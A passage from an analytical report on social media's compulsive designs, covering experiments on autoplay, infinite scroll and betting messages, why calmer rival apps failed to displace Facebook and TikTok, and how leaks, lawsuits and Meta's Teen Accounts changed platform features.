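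The finding concerns whole products, so it does not show that infinite scroll or autoplay created the trap. A TikTok without those features might trap people just as well if their friends were on it. Bursztyn and colleagues found something similar when they asked hypothetical questions about luxury brands, with 44% of owners saying they would prefer a world without any of those brands. The result still undermines the simplest defence of the platforms, that users consent to them, because for many users the $59 demanded for leaving mostly reflects how much they would dislike being left out rather than how much they like the product.

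### Changing one feature at a time

Experiments on single features test the designs more directly. In their audit of Twitter, Milli and colleagues asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. The political tweets picked by the engagement ranking scored 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. Across all tweets, however, the ranked feed scored 0.06 standard deviations higher. Users therefore had a very small preference for the ranking overall but objected to the political tweets it picked.

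The researchers also re-sorted each user's roughly twenty tweets by those answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility toward the user's own side. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. A feed built on what people say they want may therefore have drawbacks too. The audit captured each feed at only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally.

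*An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* tested autoplay more directly and found that switching it off shortened sessions. A likely reason, given in UChicago News' *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix’s autoplay*, is that viewers without autoplay took longer between episodes, which gave them time to think about whether to watch another. The participants were moderate to heavy viewers, so the effect on occasional viewers may be smaller.

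The evidence on infinite scroll is less direct, because researchers have tended to interrupt the feed instead of giving it an end. *Scrolling in the Deep* (Meinhardt, Rietzler and colleagues, 2025) followed 72 people for a week and found that those who were at home and in a low mood took longer to respond to an interruption, while sleepy people resented it less. The later trial by Meinhardt and colleagues compared a pop-up with visual and vibrating disturbances that grew stronger over about three and a half minutes. In *Seeing Your Mindless Face* (2026), 84 people watched YouTube's short videos in a laboratory furnished with cushions and blankets, and could stop at any time within 30 minutes. Experiments like these can help improve reminders, but they don't measure how much people would scroll if the feed ended.

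Interviews help explain why reminders have limited effect. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), some users said they noticed only afterwards how long they had been scrolling. Others knew at the time, so a timer would give them no new information. One kept scrolling despite a deadline, and another said, "I had that awareness, but I didn't do anything about it."

### Disguised losses and betting messages

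Slot machine players may also be wrong about what they are choosing. Someone who keeps playing because losses disguised as wins have made winning seem more common than it is believes the game is more generous than it is. But the experiments that found this effect took place in laboratories, and a laboratory session is a poor substitute for months of play with one's own money. The experiments also don't show how much more a player will lose because they misremember how often they won.

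Gambling companies also send offers by email, text message and app notification. In a 2023 Australian trial, reported in *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm*, Rockloff, Browne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when regular sports and racing bettors stop receiving them. About half of the 227 people analysed were at moderate or high risk of gambling problems, and all had said they were willing to opt out of the messages. The researchers asked a randomly chosen group to opt out with every betting company they used and send proof, then surveyed everyone every two days for two weeks.

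| Average over two weeks | Kept receiving messages | Opted out | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bets placed | 12.5 | 9.6 | −23% |
| Amount spent (Australian dollars) | 185.50 | 113.40 | −39% |
| Harms reported per survey | 0.77 | 0.25 | −67% |

Harms included feeling distressed about betting. Opting out reduced betting by more than would be expected if the messages only moved customers between companies, as the industry often argues.

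The trial is reasonable evidence that the messages increase betting, but weak evidence of how much. Rockloff and colleagues excluded 151 people from the opt-out group because they never supplied proof that they had opted out, leaving 96. People who contacted every bookmaker and forwarded the confirmations were probably more determined to cut down than those who didn't, and the control group wasn't screened in this way. The two groups were similar in age, sex and gambling risk, but the researchers did not measure determination. They also did not register their analysis in advance, relied on what people reported, and did not track other kinds of gambling, where people might have moved their money.

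It also shows that people's failure to opt out of messages is weak evidence that they want them. Every participant was willing to stop the messages and could have done so before any researcher asked.

### Whether continued use is consent

People who join these trials are unusual. In the 2020 election experiment, Meta showed invitations to 10.6 million Facebook users. About 673,000 clicked, 43,249 agreed to deactivate for $25 a week and finished enrolling, and 19,857 were in the main analysis, or about one in 500 of those invited. The people who would have demanded more than $25 may be those who get the most from Facebook or those who find it hardest to leave, and the price alone can't distinguish them. Weighting the sample to resemble the population corrects for differences in age or education, but not for the absence of people who would have demanded more. In *Digital Addiction*, such weighting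 made the estimated self-control problem larger.

Payment also makes the results harder to interpret, because a person who accepts $150 to stay off Facebook doesn't necessarily want to leave it. Choices that cost participants money or earned them nothing, such as keeping a limit for twelve weeks, are stronger evidence. But even twelve weeks is too short to show whether people would be glad of a permanent change, or what companies would offer instead.

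With those reservations, the experiments give good reason to think that people don't always want all the use they choose. Some would choose less if they decided in advance, and others stay mainly because their friends do. This doesn't necessarily mean they would want any particular feature removed. Allcott and colleagues distinguish addictive features, which users deciding in advance would choose to remove, from engaging ones, which they would choose to keep.

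The Netflix experiment comes closest to making that distinction, and its viewers disagreed about whether autoplay did them more good than harm. An equivalent trial of infinite scroll would give people several weeks with a feed that ends, then ask which version they wanted to keep.

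## Why less engagement-driven social apps did not displace the large ones

Rivals to Facebook and Instagram offer a rougher version of that trial. Since 2010, several companies have launched social apps without advertising, ranked feeds or endless posts, and anyone with a phone could move to one. If many people wanted a less compulsive app and could act on that wish, at least one of these should have won a large share of their time, and the big companies should have copied its design. Neither happened. The conclusion to draw about users depends on why the rivals stayed small.

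### What became of the rivals

| App and launch | What it did differently | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Path, 2010 | Capped the number of friends | Closed in 2018 |
| Ello, 2014 | Promised no advertising | Turned into a site for artists; closed in 2023 |
| Mastodon, 2016 | No advertising; posts in order of time | Grew when Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022; still far smaller than X |
| BeReal, 2020 | One prompt a day; no likes or followers | Boomed in 2022; sold in 2024; now carries advertising |
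| Cohost, 2022 | No ranking algorithm | Closed in 2024 |
| Bluesky, 2023 | Users can choose how their feed is ranked | Lost about half its active users between late 2024 and mid-2026 |

BeReal came closest to being a mass alternative. Once a day, at a random time, it notifies users that they have two minutes to photograph whatever they are doing. The photos disappear after 24 hours, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Voodoo snaps up photo-sharing app BeReal in €500m deal* (2024). By October 2022 people had installed the app 53 million times, but few of them used it every day, according to Cruz's *Tá crescendo?* (2022). The newsletter Platformer found that monthly users then fell from 15 million to 6 million in five months, as reported in PrimeTel's *BeReal is acquired by Voodoo for €500 million* (2024).

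BeReal (2024) gave much better figures when the French games publisher Voodoo bought the app in June 2024, announcing more than 40 million active users. Half of them opened it at least six days a week, according to *Authenticity in Social Media* (2024), a notice from Orrick, the law firm that advised BeReal on the sale. These numbers are hard to reconcile with Platformer's, unless the 6 million were actually daily users. They also come from parties with an interest in the deal.

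The €500 million price also makes BeReal look more successful than it was. Voodoo reportedly paid only a third of it up front, and the app was not yet profitable, according to Silicon Republic's *BeReal snapped up by Voodoo for €500m* (2024). The research firm Sacra estimates that BeReal had no revenue when Voodoo bought it and about $34 million in 2025. That revenue came from advertisements that Voodoo began placing among friends' photos in the United States in April 2025. Sacra's *Voodoo Monetizes BeReal Gen Z Audience* still puts BeReal's claimed audience at about 40 million a month, so even by the company's own count the app has survived without growing.

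Cohost never had an audience that large. It had no algorithm and no billionaire backer, and people had to work to find one another (Tedium, 2024). The blogger osteophage writes that a warning in 2024 led users to urge one another to buy subscriptions. The subscriptions did not raise enough money, and a second funder stepped in on condition that the company publish regular financial updates. In September 2024 the company announced that it would close, citing "lack of funding and burnout" (quoted in *Cohost to Shut Down*, 2024).

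Mastodon and Bluesky are only partial cases of users choosing less engagement-driven apps, because many people joined them out of dislike for what Musk was doing with Twitter, and both have feeds that a user can scroll for a very long time. Bluesky averaged 22.1 million monthly mobile users in the last quarter of 2024 and 10.7 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to Similarweb data reported in *Bluesky perd plus de la moitié de sa base d'utilisateurs actifs* (Frederic L., 2026). Registered accounts kept rising over the same period, to nearly 46 million, so sign-ups are a poor measure of whether an alternative has succeeded.

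### Why they stayed small

Some of the best evidence on this comes from an antitrust case. In 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Meta, alleging that it held a monopoly in "personal social networking" and had protected it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta on 18 November 2025, after a trial that lasted six weeks, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. His opinion, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025), draws on internal documents and experiments that outsiders rarely see. Much of the testimony came from Meta's executives and experts it had hired, though the FTC could cross-examine them. The FTC gave notice of an appeal in January 2026 and was still pursuing it in October, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

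Network effects protected the large apps, because a calmer app is of little use to someone whose friends are elsewhere. Bursztyn and colleagues measured this trap among students. Path limited each person to 150 connections but still needed its users' friends to join. The FTC charged that its feature for adding friends gave users no meaningful choice about the collection of their personal information, and Path settled.

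Meta's text-based network, Threads, shows the advantage of starting with an existing network. Meta launched it in 2023 and let people sign up with their Instagram accounts. By July 2026 it had 147 million daily users on mobile, against about 3 million for Bluesky. But about 29% of Bluesky's remaining monthly users opened it each day, which Frederic L. calls comparable to the rate at Threads.

Network effects did not stop TikTok, however. It arrived in the United States in 2018 and had more than 170 million monthly users there by early 2025. A feed of strangers' videos is entertaining on the first day, even if none of the user's friends have joined. Path and BeReal were built around friends, so they depended on each new user's friends joining too.

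BeReal's estimated revenue for 2025 was about 85 cents per claimed user. Meta took in $161 billion from advertising in 2024, or roughly $50 for each of Facebook's three billion or so users, although Instagram earned part of that. BeReal had only just begun selling advertisements in the United States, so the gap may narrow. But an app that people close after a few minutes can show them fewer advertisements.

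Subscriptions have not become a popular alternative. Meta offers versions of its apps without advertisements in Europe, as regulators require, for €5.99 to €7.99 a month, and the District Court found that fewer than one user in 10,000 had subscribed. This is limited evidence against a paid, calmer network, because advertisements barely bother Facebook's users, who spend only 7% more time on it when Meta removes them. People in the *Digital Addiction* experiment, by contrast, valued a tool for limiting their own use at about $6 a month.

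Lack of money better explains Cohost's closure than its small size. Revenue also had little to do with BeReal's decline in the winter of 2022, since the app was free, had no advertisements and was still running.

**Copying and obstruction by incumbents.** Large companies copy small ones quickly. After Snapchat made disappearing "stories" popular, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok added the same feature. TikTok also copied BeReal's daily photo prompt in September 2022, but dropped it the following year. If the copy had drawn people away from BeReal, it should have flourished. TikTok also copied only the prompt to post and kept its own endless feed.

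Path's supporters object instead to how Facebook treated outside developers. The FTC alleged in 2021 that Facebook invited developers to connect their apps to its network and then imposed limits that crushed some of them, including Path. The judge had earlier dismissed the first version of the FTC's complaint, partly because, according to the law firm WSGR, it did not adequately allege that such conduct was continuing or likely to recur. The 2025 ruling depended on whether Meta was a monopoly at that time, so it did not settle whether Facebook's limits crushed Path.

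An app that interrupts people less may lose them because they forget about it. BeReal partly fits this pattern, since most people who installed it did not make it a daily habit. But its random alert and two-minute deadline put pressure on users, so it is not a clean test of an app that leaves people alone. Measurement is also a problem, because the companies judge themselves mainly by time spent, and the District Court used the same measure for market share. Someone who looks at ten friends' photos, feels satisfied and puts the phone away adds very little to that measure.

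Users may have stayed with the large apps because they found strangers' videos more interesting than their friends' posts. Facebook tested this by showing some people 20% more content from friends and others 20% less. Time spent hardly changed in either group, although users tell Meta in surveys that they want to see more from friends. Friends' posts therefore did not hold people longer, but time spent doesn't measure which feed they were happier with.

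Friends had also mostly stopped posting to the feed. On a given day only about one in 20 active Facebook users posts anything original there, and long-standing users' friend lists are full of people they no longer know. Much of the conversation had moved to private messages, which outnumbered posts on Facebook by 63 to one as early as 2018. A group chat has no videos from strangers and usually doesn't rank messages, and it ends when the friends stop talking. Some of the people who might have wanted Path or Cohost probably already had what they wanted in a messaging app, often one owned by Meta.

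No single explanation covers all six apps. Network effects fit the most apps, and a lack of money explains Cohost's closure. For BeReal, which did persuade groups of friends to join together, the most likely explanation is that one photo a day gave them too little reason to come back.

The disappointing results of six calmer apps can't establish that people prefer compulsive ones. Most new social networks fail whatever their design. Vine, an app for six-second looping videos, closed in 2017, but its closure does not show that the public dislikes short videos. The calmer apps also differed from Facebook in funding, staff, features and number of existing users, so their results can't be attributed to having a feed that ends. The sample also includes only apps that attracted enough attention to be remembered. A fair test would compare two apps with the same friends and content, only one of which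 had an endless feed. The results do bear on the narrower question of market correction, because whatever held the calmer apps back, they never took enough users from the large companies to make those companies remove any engagement-driven features.

### How competition spread endless short video

TikTok did draw enough users to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Americans spend more than 70% of their TikTok time on its main feed, the For You page, where an algorithm picks short videos by predicting what each person will want to watch next. Young adults cut their time on Facebook by a quarter as TikTok spread among them. In 2021 Meta estimated that Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok were using Facebook 17% to 26% less because of it.

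Meta responded to TikTok by adding Reels, a feed of short recommended videos, to Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021. YouTube added Shorts and Snapchat added Spotlight. The District Court described all three as clones of TikTok's product. TikTok told Australian regulators that Reels, Shorts and its own videos were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable in function and user experience".

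By January 2025, Americans were spending only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Most Instagram time went to Reels, whose share had more than tripled in two years. The judge pointed to TikTok as a cause, but also to smartphones, cheaper mobile data, better recommendation algorithms, stale lists of friends and a growing reluctance to post in public. Meta's executives and board papers, however, described Reels as a response to TikTok. Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024. Reels also carried fewer advertisements than the rest of Meta's apps, and TikTok estimated that the shift would cost Meta 6% of its advertising revenue in 2022.

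So customers who leave can force a very large company to rebuild its main product at a loss. In this case, their departure pushed the company towards a more absorbing design, as Ichihashi and Kim's model of competition for scarce attention predicts.

Meta measured how absorbing Reels was by giving it to most Instagram users and withholding it from a control group. People with Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram and opened it over 10% more often. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he could think of nothing else that had come close to affecting time spent as much. Judge Boasberg concluded that the move to Reels looked like "a profit-maximizing corporation giving its customers what they want".

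That conclusion treats extra time as a sign of benefit, an inference Kleinberg and colleagues warned against. Better evidence for the judge's view is that people with Reels in the same experiment were about 5% less likely to stop using Instagram. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a feed that became harder to stop scrolling without becoming more valuable would give users more reason to quit, so the lower rate suggests that Reels had some real value for them. But the control group could get similar videos from TikTok, so some of those who left may have gone there for more of them. Present-biased users can also stay with a product they would rather use less.

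The economist John List, working for Meta, studied where people spend their time when they use an app less. He tracked 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those he paid cut their use by about two-thirds. List divided each app's share of the freed time by its usual share of the person's phone time. If YouTube normally took 10% of someone's phone time and received 21% of the freed time, its ratio would be 2.1.

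| App | Ratio when people cut Facebook | Ratio when people cut Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

Apart from the phone's browser, which had a ratio of 1.6 in the Instagram group, no other app had a ratio much above 1. People with a financial reason to leave one large feed turned disproportionately to the other large feeds, and no small, less engagement-driven app stood out.

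The same thing happened on a larger scale when India banned TikTok in 2020, and much of the app's use moved to Facebook and Instagram. Nine months later, Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook and 150% more on Instagram. In a weighted average of other countries that had followed the same trend before the ban, time on Facebook had not changed and time on Instagram had risen by about 25%.

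Users became unhappier with Meta over these years, and the FTC argued that they stayed because they had nowhere else to go. Judge Boasberg thought the survey results mostly reflected news coverage. Either way, the unhappiness did Meta's business little harm. One of the company's internal studies found that users' opinion of Facebook had no significant and consistent effect on how much they posted, commented or liked, or on advertising revenue.

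### Blocking apps and simple phones

Companies did sell ways to limit social media use, but mostly as separate products. Some sell apps that block a feed or make the user wait before it opens. Others, such as the maker of the Light Phone, sell phones that make calls and send messages but have no social media. These products avoid the problem that caused Path and Cohost to fail, because one person can use them without persuading friends to do the same.

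The best evidence that such products can work comes from the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which participants set limits on their own use, though an ordinary blocker probably achieves less. A simple phone is harder to get around than a blocker, but its owner also loses maps, banking and group chats, and may still keep a smartphone.

Sales of products such as app blockers would be evidence that some people want to use the large apps less. But these products put little pressure on Meta or TikTok, because a customer who buys a blocker still has an account, sees advertisements and gives friends a reason to stay.

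Developers keep trying to build calmer social networks. In August 2026, two apps that deliver messages at the pace of a carrier pigeon were attracting users, according to International Business Times' *Carrier Pigeon Apps Roost and Carrier Pidge Surge in Popularity* (2026). BeReal attracted tens of millions of users in its first boom, so how many people still use the pigeon apps after a year will be a better measure of their success than their early popularity.

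## What leaks and exposés changed on social platforms

Rivals with calmer designs were too small to put pressure on Facebook or TikTok, but bad publicity was harder to ignore. From 2017 onwards, former employees, leaked documents and state lawsuits embarrassed both companies, which often announced new measures around the same time. Most of these measures did not change the feed.

### Former insiders and the 2018 feed

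In late 2017 some of the people who had built social media began to criticise it publicly. Sean Parker, Facebook's first president, said its founders had knowingly exploited a weakness in human psychology. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, was campaigning against apps built to capture attention. In mid-December Facebook's researchers acknowledged that too much passive scrolling can be bad for people, according to Nieman Lab.

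Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, responded on 11 January 2018 by announcing that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mostly with friends and family, over the kind of scrolling that critics called addictive. Ingram reported in *Zuckerberg changes Facebook's focus to be more 'meaningful'* that Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on the site at first.

Three weeks later, Zuckerberg reported that changes to Facebook had cut its use by about 50 million hours a day, or 5%, which is roughly two minutes for each of its 1.4 billion daily users. Huddleston (2018), in *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes*, attributed the drop to the new friends-and-family ranking. But the figure was for the last quarter of 2017, before Facebook had announced that ranking, and WGBH (2018) traced it to earlier changes to Facebook's video recommendations.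 Showing fewer viral videos was still a correction, because it made everyone's feed less absorbing. It didn't last, since Facebook added its own endless feed of short videos in 2021.

Facebook had a second motive for the January ranking change, which Zuckerberg did not publicize. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the internal point system that Facebook used to measure the new ranking's success. A like was worth 1 point, a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30, with multipliers for how the people involved were connected. Before multipliers, a quarrel with 20 significant comments scored the same as a photograph with 600 likes.

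In tests that August, time on Facebook had fallen, as Zuckerberg predicted, but the decline in comments had slowed and the number of daily users had mostly improved. Users surveyed by Facebook said their feeds had got worse. Company researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage because it drew comments and reshares. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. This is the party's own account of its motives, and nobody can check what it would have posted otherwise. In a memo to staff, Facebook replied that research on wellbeing had driven the change and that American polarization began decades before social media.

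Facebook's 2018 ranking change replaced one engagement target with another. Its data scientists later proposed fixes, including an end to boosting posts that the algorithm expected to attract comments and shares as they passed down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020, after early tests showed that this reduced false content, Facebook stopped the boost for civic and health posts only. Zuckerberg was unwilling to go further if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interactions that the 2018 change was meant to increase.

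Other companies responded to the criticism of 2017 and 2018 by adding screen-time dashboards. Apple and Google built them into their phones in 2018, and that August Facebook and Instagram added their own, which counted daily minutes and offered an optional reminder. None of these dashboards changed a feed, and Allcott and colleagues noted that few people use such tools.

Further scandal didn't necessarily make Facebook more willing to change. Eli Pariser, who runs a project on healthier online spaces, had discussed polarization with Facebook officials and saw sincere soul-searching there after the 2016 election. In The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (2020), he says the mood turned defensive after March 2018, when the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained data on tens of millions of users.

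### Haugen's documents

Frances Haugen, a product manager who had worked on misinformation at Facebook, left in 2021 with a large collection of internal documents. The Wall Street Journal began publishing stories based on them that September. She told a Senate subcommittee that Facebook "chooses profit over safety every day" (Haugen, 2021, *Statement of Frances Haugen*). She did not expect publicity alone to change this, and asked Congress for new rules and full access to the company's data for independent research.

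The best-known documents came from Instagram's researchers, who had spent three years studying the app's effects on young users, using methods that included focus groups, diary studies and surveys. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) reported that 32% of teenage girls said that when they felt bad about their bodies, Instagram made them feel worse. One slide summarized a similar finding as "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls", although the research was about girls who already had such issues. Among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced them to Instagram.

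The researchers also found that teenagers wanted to spend less time on Instagram but lacked the self-control to do so. One research manager wrote that teenagers felt they "have to be present". They had both the self-control problem that Allcott and colleagues measured in adults and the fear of missing out that Bursztyn and colleagues found among students.

These studies were weaker than the headlines suggested. Some had small samples, and the researchers said cause and effect were unclear. They also concluded that most teenagers could manage the effects of comparing themselves with others. GPB reported that Neil Potts, a Facebook vice president, told NPR that most respondents reported a net benefit to their mental health, but conceded that girls felt worse about their bodies after using the apps.

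The documents also showed how Facebook chose one of its remedies. Teenagers had said in focus groups that "like" counts made them anxious, so Instagram tested hiding the counts and found no change in overall wellbeing. Executives argued for releasing the feature anyway because press and parents would take it as a sign that Instagram cared. Instagram gave users the option to hide the counts in May 2021. The test also suggests that removing a feature users blame for their distress may not make them feel better.

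**Instagram Kids.** The leak had its clearest effect on an app that Facebook had not yet released. Instagram Kids was planned as an ad-free version of Instagram for children aged 10 to 12 who had a parent's permission, according to PBS. EPIC's *Facebook Pauses Development of “Instagram Kids”* (2021) recounts that news of the plan got out in March 2021 and that campaigners and politicians asked Facebook to drop it. State attorneys general also objected. Despite six months of objections, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in an interview for the Journal's article of 14 September that the app was still in development.

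On 27 September 2021, Mosseri paused Instagram Kids. The Journal's stories and the Senate investigation that followed them are the obvious explanation for such a quick reversal. In *Pausing ‘Instagram Kids’ and Building Parental Supervision Tools* (2021), Mosseri still called the app "the right thing to do", because children were already lying about their age to join apps meant for older users. The pause may have kept some children from starting early, but it did not change Instagram for people already using it.

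On 7 December 2021, a day before Mosseri was due to testify to the Senate, Instagram launched **Take a Break**, a prompt suggesting a pause after a long session (Thorbecke, 2021, *Instagram rolls out features to protect young users amid mounting controversies*). The timing suggests that the leak at least sped up the launch. But Facebook's researchers had told the Journal before the September article that they were already testing such a prompt, so Instagram might have released it anyway.

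Users had to switch the reminders on themselves. Mosseri said that more than 90% of teenagers who did so kept them on, but the company released no figures on how many people left the app after a reminder, according to BusinessLIVE's *Instagram to nudge users to ‘take a break’ from scrolling* (2021). An internal document that came out in a California courtroom in 2026 showed that only 1.8% of teenagers had been using the feature at one point, as Michigan Public's *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (2026) reports. These figures imply that about 18 of every 1,000 teenagers turned the reminders on and about 16 kept them on.

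George Volichenko, a former data scientist on Instagram's wellbeing team, gave an even lower figure of about two in every 1,000 weekly teenage users. He testified that Instagram had considered turning the prompt on for everyone but decided against it because it would have hurt the company's core metrics, according to The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*. Meta, Facebook's name since 2021, pointed out that even this share amounted to hundreds of thousands of teenagers.

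Mosseri explained the low numbers by saying "Most teens didn't want it" (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). But a teenager who never opens a settings menu has not turned anything down, and Instagram's own research had found that teenagers wanted to spend less time on the app. Volichenko also said many people inside the company feared that turning safety features on for everyone would greatly reduce use. That fear suggests they did not expect nearly every teenager to dismiss the prompt.

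### TikTok's 60-minute prompt

TikTok did turn its reminder on by default. In March 2023 it announced a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18, though teenagers aged 13 and over who reached it could enter a passcode and keep watching. In October 2024, after an investigation by 14 attorneys general, several states sued TikTok. The public learned what the limit achieved only because Kentucky redacted its complaint so badly that reporters could copy and paste the hidden text. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) described that text.

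In an experiment TikTok had run, teenagers' daily time on the app fell 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes before the prompt to about 107 with it. The firmer limits in *Digital Addiction* cut use by 16%. The comparison is rough because those participants were adults who had chosen their own limits, but age alone is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

According to the complaint, TikTok's first measure of success for the tool was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage", and reducing teenagers' screen time was not among the measures. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* reports that TikTok planned to "revisit the design" if the prompt cut teenagers' use by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. Manila Bulletin (2024) adds that an executive approved the tool only if it barely affected the company's core metrics. One project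 manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent."

TikTok replied that the complaint cherry-picked misleading quotes and took outdated documents out of context. That may be true of the quotes, which prosecutors selected to win a case. The reply is less convincing about the experiment, because TikTok could release the full results if the effect was larger than Kentucky alleged.

The reminder shows that a default setting is only as effective as the feature it turns on. Every teenager saw the reminder without having to look for it, but it was easy to get past and didn't change the feed.

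### Teen Accounts and the outside tests

Meta's largest package of changes came in September 2024, when it began moving all teenagers on Instagram into Teen Accounts. These accounts are private by default, restrict who can message the user, mute notifications between 10 pm and 7 am, and show a reminder to leave the app after 60 minutes of use in a day. Users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen these settings. Meta announced the accounts just before a House hearing on the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would make platforms responsible for harmful design. Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) calls the timing "almost certainly not coincidental", though Fairplay is a campaign group that supports the bill.

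Muting notifications at night is a correction, and a fairly strong one for users under 16, who can't undo it by themselves. The scrolling feed only gained a reminder, though parents can set a firm daily limit. Few parents use similar tools on other platforms. New America's *Youth Deserve a Thoughtful, Holistic Approach to Online Safety* reports that fewer than 1% of minors on Discord and Snapchat have parents who use the monitoring tools.

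Meta said in 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 had kept the default restrictions. These users need permission to opt out, so the figure doesn't measure how many wanted the restrictions. But compared with the 1.8% who had used the optional break prompt, it shows that a company can achieve much more by changing a default than by adding an optional feature.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, tested whether Meta's safety measures for teenagers worked. He ran a first round of tests in March 2025 and a second that summer with Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University. They created accounts for imaginary teenagers, parents and strangers with bad intentions, then acted out a situation that should trigger each measure. They tested 47 of the 53 measures listed on Meta's website.

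| Rating | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ineffective or no longer available | 30 | 64% |
| Reduced harm, with notable limitations | 9 | 19% |
| Worked as advertised | 8 | 17% |

Seven of the 47 features were meant to limit time on the app, and five failed. A "nighttime nudge" should have appeared after 10 minutes of late-night scrolling, but nothing happened when testers scrolled for longer than that. A teenager could dismiss the daily time reminder until the next day. Anyone who wanted notifications only for friends' messages had to go through 50 switches on 10 screens. The mode that silences notifications generally worked.

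Meta called the findings "dangerously speculative", according to the San Antonio Observer. The partners who published the test included bereaved parents campaigning for new laws, but the university researchers took no part in the sections recommending legislation. Meta's list consisted of past announcements, so a tool it had since replaced could count as a failure. Take a Break may be one such tool. The testers found no sign of it in 2025, although Mosseri later testified that Meta had made it the default for teenagers in late 2024. The 60-minute reminder may have replaced it.

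A larger audit in June 2026, by researchers at the same two universities, tested 86 safety features on four platforms and failed 51 of them, according to NYU's *Many Child Safety Features on Social Apps Don't Work, Report Finds*. Duffy reported for CNN, in *More than half of social media child safety features aren't working*, that the failure rate was 73% on Snapchat, 66% on Instagram, 55% on YouTube and 50% on TikTok. The audit also failed tools that worked but were hard to find, so its Instagram figure isn't directly comparable with the one from 2025. On Instagram, YouTube and TikTok, users could still snooze the prompt to take a break.

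Meta called this audit "fundamentally flawed" and said that teenagers with Teen Accounts were spending less time on Instagram at night. If true, that would matter more than how many features were broken, because test accounts can show whether a reminder appears but not whether real teenagers put their phones down. Meta could settle the question by publishing its usage data.

### Before, after and what might have happened anyway

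| Change | What came before it | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer viral videos on Facebook, late 2017 | Criticism of passive viewing | Partial removal, later reversed |
| "Meaningful social interactions" ranking, January 2018 | The same criticism, and falling engagement | Nothing: a new engagement target |
| Screen-time dashboards, 2018 | Criticism by former insiders | Optional tool |
| Less boost for reshared civic and health posts, 2020 | Warnings from Facebook's staff | Removal, for those subjects |
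| Hidden "like" counts, May 2021 | Complaints by teenagers | Optional tool |
| Pause of Instagram Kids, September 2021 | Haugen's documents | Nothing for existing users; a planned app halted |
| Take a Break, December 2021 | Haugen's documents and a Senate hearing | Optional tool |
| TikTok's 60-minute prompt, 2023 | Wider concern about teenagers' screen time | Label, on by default |
| Teen Accounts, September 2024 | Lawsuits by states and a bill in Congress | New default for notifications; label for scrolling |

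The middle column lists earlier events, which aren't necessarily causes. Comparing what happened before and after a scandal doesn't show what the company would have done without it. Facebook had commercial reasons to change its ranking in 2018, and Take a Break was already in testing when the Journal published Haugen's documents. Even the 5% fall in time spent was easy to attribute to the wrong change.

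Comparing a company that suffered a leak with similar companies that did not would help isolate the effect of leaks, but the existing evidence is only suggestive. TikTok introduced its reminder prompt more than a year before its own internal documents came out, which suggests that general concern about teenagers was enough to produce it. But Haugen's disclosures may have frightened the whole industry, in which case TikTok is not a useful comparison. Instagram Kids is stronger evidence that leaks have an effect, because Mosseri had confirmed the plan so soon before dropping it.

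Meta's revenue and user numbers show no sign that customers punished it for long. Facebook's revenue rose 47% in 2017 to more than $40 billion (Nehanda Radio, 2018) and reached $86 billion in 2020. In 2024, three years after Haugen's testimony, Meta took in $161 billion from advertising. Facebook's daily users rose from 1.37 billion to 1.4 billion in the quarter when time spent fell by 5%. Instagram had 2 billion daily users by July 2026.

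The Quint notes that Facebook lost daily users in the United States and Canada in late 2017, and Meta's revenue fell by about 1% in 2022, the year after the leak. Meta blamed the 2022 fall largely on competition and on Apple's new privacy rules, which made its advertisements harder to target. Meta might have grown faster without the scandals, but any customers and advertisers it lost because of them were too few to stop its revenue from roughly quadrupling in seven years.

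### Leaks as evidence for lawsuits

Judging a leak by what a company does in the following months may be unfair. In November 2021, two months after the Journal's first stories, several state attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's efforts to attract young people. States sued Meta in 2023, and a year later Meta introduced Teen Accounts. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay nearly $17 billion and add child-safety measures to settle claims by 47 states (Clausen and Fernandez, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*).

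The states accused Meta of hiding what it knew about the dangers of its apps, and the internal research Haugen leaked was well suited to supporting that claim. Even when a leak changes little by embarrassing a company, it may therefore have more effect as evidence in a lawsuit.

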